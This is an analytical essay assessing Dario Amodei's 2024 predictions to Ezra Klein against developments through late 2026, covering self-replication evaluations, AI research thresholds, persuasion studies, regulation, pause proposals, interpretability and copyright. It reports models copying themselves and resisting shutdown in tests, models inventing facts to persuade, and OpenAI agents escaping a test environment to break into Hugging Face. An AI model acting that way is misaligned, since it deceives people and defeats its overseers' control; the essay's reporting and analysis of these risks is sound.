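To replicate and survive on its own, a model must get hold of its own weights, find computers to run on, pay for them, and then keep running when people try to shut it down. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test simpler versions of these skills with tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half of the tasks would trigger ASL-3. Anthropic deliberately set these thresholds low so that a model would reach them before it posed a real danger.

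In October 2024, six months after the interview, Anthropic downgraded the test to a "checkpoint" that would lead to further study and faster preparation, because it had concluded that replication skills at that level did not justify ASL-3 safeguards. By 2025 the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 appears to have passed it, with a METR time horizon of at least 12 hours. None of the 2026 thresholds is about replication, although the one on sabotage covers some of the same worry.

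Published tests of the separate skills, run in controlled environments, showed rapid improvement between 2023 and 2025. Models did well on many of the steps but had more trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably. These results fit "pretty close" on a generous reading, but Amodei never said what score would count as close. The tests also lack the main obstacle to survival, which is people who notice the copy and switch it off, so even success at every step would not show how long a model could last outside a laboratory.

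This part of the forecast drew the headlines in 2024 and is the hardest to settle. The trend is in the direction he predicted, and his forecast runs to the end of 2028.

### AI research, which he left out

Anthropic has said that it reached one of its most serious thresholds, one that Amodei did not mention to Klein. In its 2023 policy, the company listed autonomous AI research among its guesses about ASL-4, and it added a proper threshold for it in October 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence (Anthropic, 2026).

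The current threshold is higher. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, a company's models reach it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also reach it if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, automated research is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

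Doubling the rate here means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic gives the example of a field where computing power and efficiency each triple every year, so the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it would grow by a factor of about 9 × 9 = 81 in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since twice the effort rarely produces twice the progress.

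In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and said it had not observed the required change in its current models. A few days earlier, METR had published an estimate that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled. Because Anthropic relied on expected models, it could warn of the change before it happened, as a warning system should. This also makes the announcement a forecast, by the company whose chief executive made the 2024 forecasts.

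The definition of ASL-4 that Amodei gave Klein did not include AI research, so Anthropic's announcement that it expected ASL-4 in 2026 cannot count in his favour. The omission is odd, because his own company's policy listed AI research at the time.

### Persuasion

Amodei said ASL-4 would probably cover persuasion, which he and Klein discussed for longer than biology. Three days before the episode came out, Anthropic published an experiment on how well its models change people's minds, and Klein had read a draft.

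The researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have firm opinions, such as rules for space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims on each, 56 in all. For every claim, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Anthropic's models wrote arguments of the same length from four different prompts. Other participants rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument, and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the change between the two ratings, averaged over three readers for each argument. The study had 3,832 participants.

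Each generation of models was more persuasive than the last, and Claude 3 Opus did not differ from the human writers by a statistically significant amount. Most readers moved by one point or not at all. As a check, the researchers showed people arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and those had almost no effect.

The most persuasive of the four prompts allowed the model to invent facts, statistics and sources. Amodei told Klein that these deceptive arguments were slightly more persuasive than the human ones. This worried him because people use good writing as a rough sign of truth. False claims online tend to be carelessly written, and a model that writes them well makes that sign unreliable.

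Klein objected that the experiment, which tested single short essays, had left out everything that would make AI dangerous. A campaign, he argued, would give the model personal data about each voter, perhaps including search history, and let it argue back and forth for as long as necessary, with millions of people at once. Amodei agreed completely. Later experiments have tested both conversation and personal data, and they support Klein much better on conversation than on data.

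Early evidence suggested that personal data made A.I. more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political party. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than with a human opponent, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 26% to 161%. This means that GPT-4 did better about 64% of the time when the two differed in persuasiveness. Without the facts, it was not clearly better than a person.

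A far larger study, however, found that personalisation added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect on average. The AI Security Institute and several universities ran three experiments with over 76,000 participants, 19 models and more than 700 political issues, and Hackenburg and colleagues published the results in *Science* in December 2025. Training a model specifically to persuade made much more difference than personalisation, increasing its effect by up to 51%. Conversations changed minds 41% to 52% more than a single written message from the same model, so Klein was right that one-shot essays understate the effect. Roughly two fifths of the change in people's views remained a month later.

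These experiments used survey answers and basic personal details, which reveal much less than years of someone's searches. Klein's more intrusive version is still largely untested, for good ethical reasons.

Elections are a harder test, because voters often have firm views. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month, Lin and colleagues had models argue for a candidate in conversations with about 2,300 Americans in 2024, and with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Those are large effects for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to talk to a model about politics, and a real campaign would first have to get people to do so.

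Both studies found that the models persuaded mainly by supplying facts and evidence, and that accuracy was a problem. In the *Science* experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Anthropic had a similar result in 2024, but its researchers had told the model that it could make things up. In the later work, accuracy fell even when nobody asked the models to lie, apparently because a model that makes more claims in a conversation gets more of them wrong.

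Models are not always more persuasive than people, either. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 competed in live conversations against people who had an incentive to persuade, the models' advantage depended on which model was used and whether it was arguing for a true or a false answer. The advantage also shrank over repeated conversations, while the human persuaders stayed about as effective. This counts against the idea that a model can persuade someone just by continuing to talk to them.

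Despite what Amodei told Klein, persuasion never became a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. A footnote in the 2025 version acknowledges the risk but describes the ability as "not yet sufficiently understood" to include, and versions 3.0 and 3.4 have no threshold for it either. Anthropic relies instead on its rules for customers, which already banned using Claude for political campaigning and lobbying in 2024. Amodei pointed out in the interview that such a ban applies only to one company's customers.

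## Did governments step in, and who holds the power?

A company can control only what its own customers do, so Amodei's plan for handling AI's dangers depended on governments. He expected other companies to adopt policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Once most of them had, lawmakers could turn the policies into law without fearing that the rules would kill the industry. Then, perhaps in 2025, someone would demonstrate "something truly scary", such as a model that could help make a biological weapon, ideally before it had hurt anyone. After seeing the danger demonstrated, companies and generals who would never give up an advantage because of a projected trend might accept limits.

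Amodei doubted that AI development could be stopped for long. In *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, he calls a one-year stop in 2027 "probably feasible" but a ten-year stop "really hard", because other countries would build the models, people would break the law and the economic pressure would be immense. He thought government might need a role in "stewarding this technology" at ASL-4, the AI safety level at which models could strengthen hostile states or come close to surviving on their own.

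### From company policy to law

The early steps went much as Amodei hoped. When he spoke to Klein, OpenAI had already published a policy like Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind was working on one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, reports that 11 other companies had such policies by March 2026, and that these policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

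California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required companies to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August 2024 Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it the next month, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost regardless of how people used them. Amodei had mixed feelings about the bill because rules written too early can miss the real risks. He writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had seen this problem in its own policy, where requirements that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance work.

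SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, from December 2025, is similar. The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and it allows the European Commission to demand that a company withdraw a model.

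The American laws therefore hold companies to policies that the companies write themselves and can change. SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models of 2026 fall below that threshold, though the largest may not. Lawmakers assumed, as Amodei did, that the most capable models would need ever larger training runs.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

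Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language and turned some of the strongest safeguards, such as security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk depends on every leading developer. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could mean very expensive precautions or a halt.

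Critics reply that the promise made it embarrassing to release an unsafe model. A real pause would have shown that Anthropic believed its own warnings and might have pushed governments to act. Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending the release would have the same effect. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

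The promise was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if a rival was merely about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest admission to a promise that the company would break. That seems right, but it also supports Klein's point to Amodei in 2024 that in a race there is always some reason to keep going.

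### The order of June 2026

The frightening demonstration came in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, and it involved hacking rather than biology. Amodei had told Klein he hoped people would "learn bloodlessly", and this demonstration gave them the chance to. In his June essay, he argued that Mythos Preview had left no doubt about AI's strategic importance, and that laws requiring companies to disclose their safety work were no longer enough.

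He proposed a system like the one the US Federal Aviation Administration runs for aircraft. Independent experts would test the largest models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

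The government did step in that month, without any of these mechanisms. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer.

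Anthropic said officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a possible narrow weakness, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. It told customers that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", LBC (2026) reported. Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the order, according to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026).

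The legal basis was also uncertain. Export controls had previously covered chips and chipmaking tools. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether a company exports anything when someone abroad types a prompt and receives a reply.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist. The dispute shows why Amodei wanted protection against arbitrary decisions. It doesn't prove that the June order was a punishment, and relations had been improving.

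The shutdown was short. By the end of June the Commerce Department had authorised release to specific trusted partners, and the government had set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models before release. By December the public could use a newer model, Fable 5.2. The government did step in, as Amodei had expected it would once models became dangerous enough, but it acted by letter, against a single company, and without the independent tests he wanted.

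### The calls to slow down

In 2024 Amodei said, "I doubt we can slow down that much." He was no more hopeful in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that he couldn't see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* quotes the passage where he calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to restrain it at all.

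His company's position began to change in June. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic made this conditional on its peers agreeing and on some means of enforcement. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules.

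In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI paused parts of its development in response, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Late that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Amodei was among the signers.

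Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) quotes him calling that growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down". In 2024 he had expected enormous changes soon because of exponential growth, which he now gave as his reason for delaying them.

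The essay suggests placing outside evaluators inside every leading company and coordinating safety standards among democracies, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei thought a proper slowdown would probably also require cooperation with authoritarian countries, which he had found impossible to imagine in January. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns to legislation, including a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

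On 30 November, OpenAI made its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text and rises and falls with its loss.

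Kaplan objected within days that perplexity fails to measure much of what makes models capable. Under a perplexity limit, OpenAI's o3 would count as weaker than GPT-4.5, although it is much more capable. A company could stay under the limit and keep improving its models through reinforcement learning.

Even with a good measure, each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on the story investors were telling about AI. In September the Treasury answered, "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. Amodei's idea of a one-year stop in 2027 has more support among the people who would have to stop than he could have expected in 2024, but they still lack a binding agreement and the American government's backing.

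### Has interpretability caught up?

Amodei wanted a pause mainly to give researchers time to understand the models. Klein doubted they were close, because the celebrated breakthroughs in interpretability, the effort to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, came from toy models. He compared them to understanding an inchworm while trying to build a superintelligence. Amodei replied that researchers were making substantial progress on models from about six months earlier, though he shared the worry that the technology was advancing faster than their understanding of it. He was also encouraged by signals inside some models that could show when their output was false.

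In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei set Anthropic a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. In September 2026 he still acknowledged that researchers understood only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside the models, as Olson (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*.

Three months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team would move away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text had gone better, and Anthropic was already using monitors based on such tools, but these weren't reliable enough to be the main defence. Amodei's narrower hope of catching bad behaviour by looking inside a model has partly come true, but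 researchers still don't fully understand the models.

### Who should hold the power?

Amodei told Klein he was uncomfortable with how much power his job might bring. When people asked what he would do with AGI once he built it, he wanted to answer, "Who do you think you're talking to? Like a king?" He said private control might be fine for the moment, but in the end there was "something undemocratic about that much power concentration".

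Klein had heard some version of this from the heads of most AI companies, and it reminded him of the prayer "Lord, grant me chastity but not yet." The companies would give up power later, when they had more money and more famous founders and society depended on their products. Amazon had just invested $2.75 billion in Anthropic and was unlikely to want the government to take it over.

Klein also doubted that a willing chief executive could do it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had the authority to put the company's mission before profit, fired Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Klein was convinced that the quarrel wasn't about safety, but it showed him that the board didn't work as an off switch. He knew of no private companies that had built something so powerful and then handed it to the public at its peak.

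Amodei agreed that Klein was right to be sceptical. He suggested that companies might hand over only the most dangerous capabilities and keep selling the rest. He pointed out that states had got industries to do unprofitable things in the two world wars because everyone understood it was an emergency. Klein was not reassured, because it had taken world wars to make that happen. Amodei could only hope for a convincing demonstration without a disaster, and insisted that by "not now" he didn't mean when he was old and grey.

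So far, events have favored Klein's argument. There has been no handover, and the money involved has grown enormously. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion when it filed to go public, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Its refusal of the military's terms also complicates Amodei's position. Many people would approve of keeping AI out of domestic surveillance, but the refusal meant a private company was deciding what an elected government could do with the technology.

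By 2026 Amodei had moved away from the idea that power should simply pass to the state. In a passage of *The Adolescence of Technology* quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he follows a warning about authoritarian governments by calling AI companies the "next tier of risk". They own the data centres, understand the models best and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. In June he wrote that AI could not safely be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He proposed a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, limits on the government's bulk purchase of personal data, and stronger independent oversight of AI companies. This is a better answer than the one he gave Klein, because it doesn't assume that the state will be trustworthy.

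In November 2026 the argument shifted from which people should hold power to whether people should hold it. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decisions to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, defended human control. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, from one that governs society, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, which is consistent with what he told Klein.

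Sceptics have long suspected that the warnings serve Anthropic. The usual name for this charge, according to Bloomberg, is "doom marketing", meaning advertising a product by calling it dangerously good. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares by describing a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that held every company to the same pace would tend to keep the leader in front. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model should not use that model for its own frontier research, which is the reverse of what Anthropic did.

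However, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale and accepted a government blacklisting rather than change its rules for military use. Both decisions lost it business, so pure marketing is an unlikely explanation. But Karpf's question remains even if Amodei is sincere, because he would still have investors and still shouldn't set the rules for his own industry. Amodei told Klein much the same in 2024.

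### Did the courts call it fair use?

Klein also asked about the people whose work had been used to train the models. He said Claude could imitate his style quite well, but Anthropic hadn't paid him. Amodei answered that training on publicly available web pages was more like human learning than copying. He expected the law to treat it as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

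In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, largely agreed. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors, he ruled that training Claude on their books was highly transformative and therefore fair use, and that scanning printed books Anthropic had bought was also fair use. But he ruled that downloading more than seven million pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

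The first ruling to test Amodei's forecast supported it, but the ruling is narrow. A district court's decision doesn't bind other courts, the case was about books rather than web pages, and the authors hadn't alleged that Claude reproduced their work for its users. Two days later another judge in the same district, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case but warned that training without permission would often be illegal, because the resulting models could flood the market with competing works. Some authors did get the cheque Klein had asked about, but it compensated them for the piracy rather than the training.
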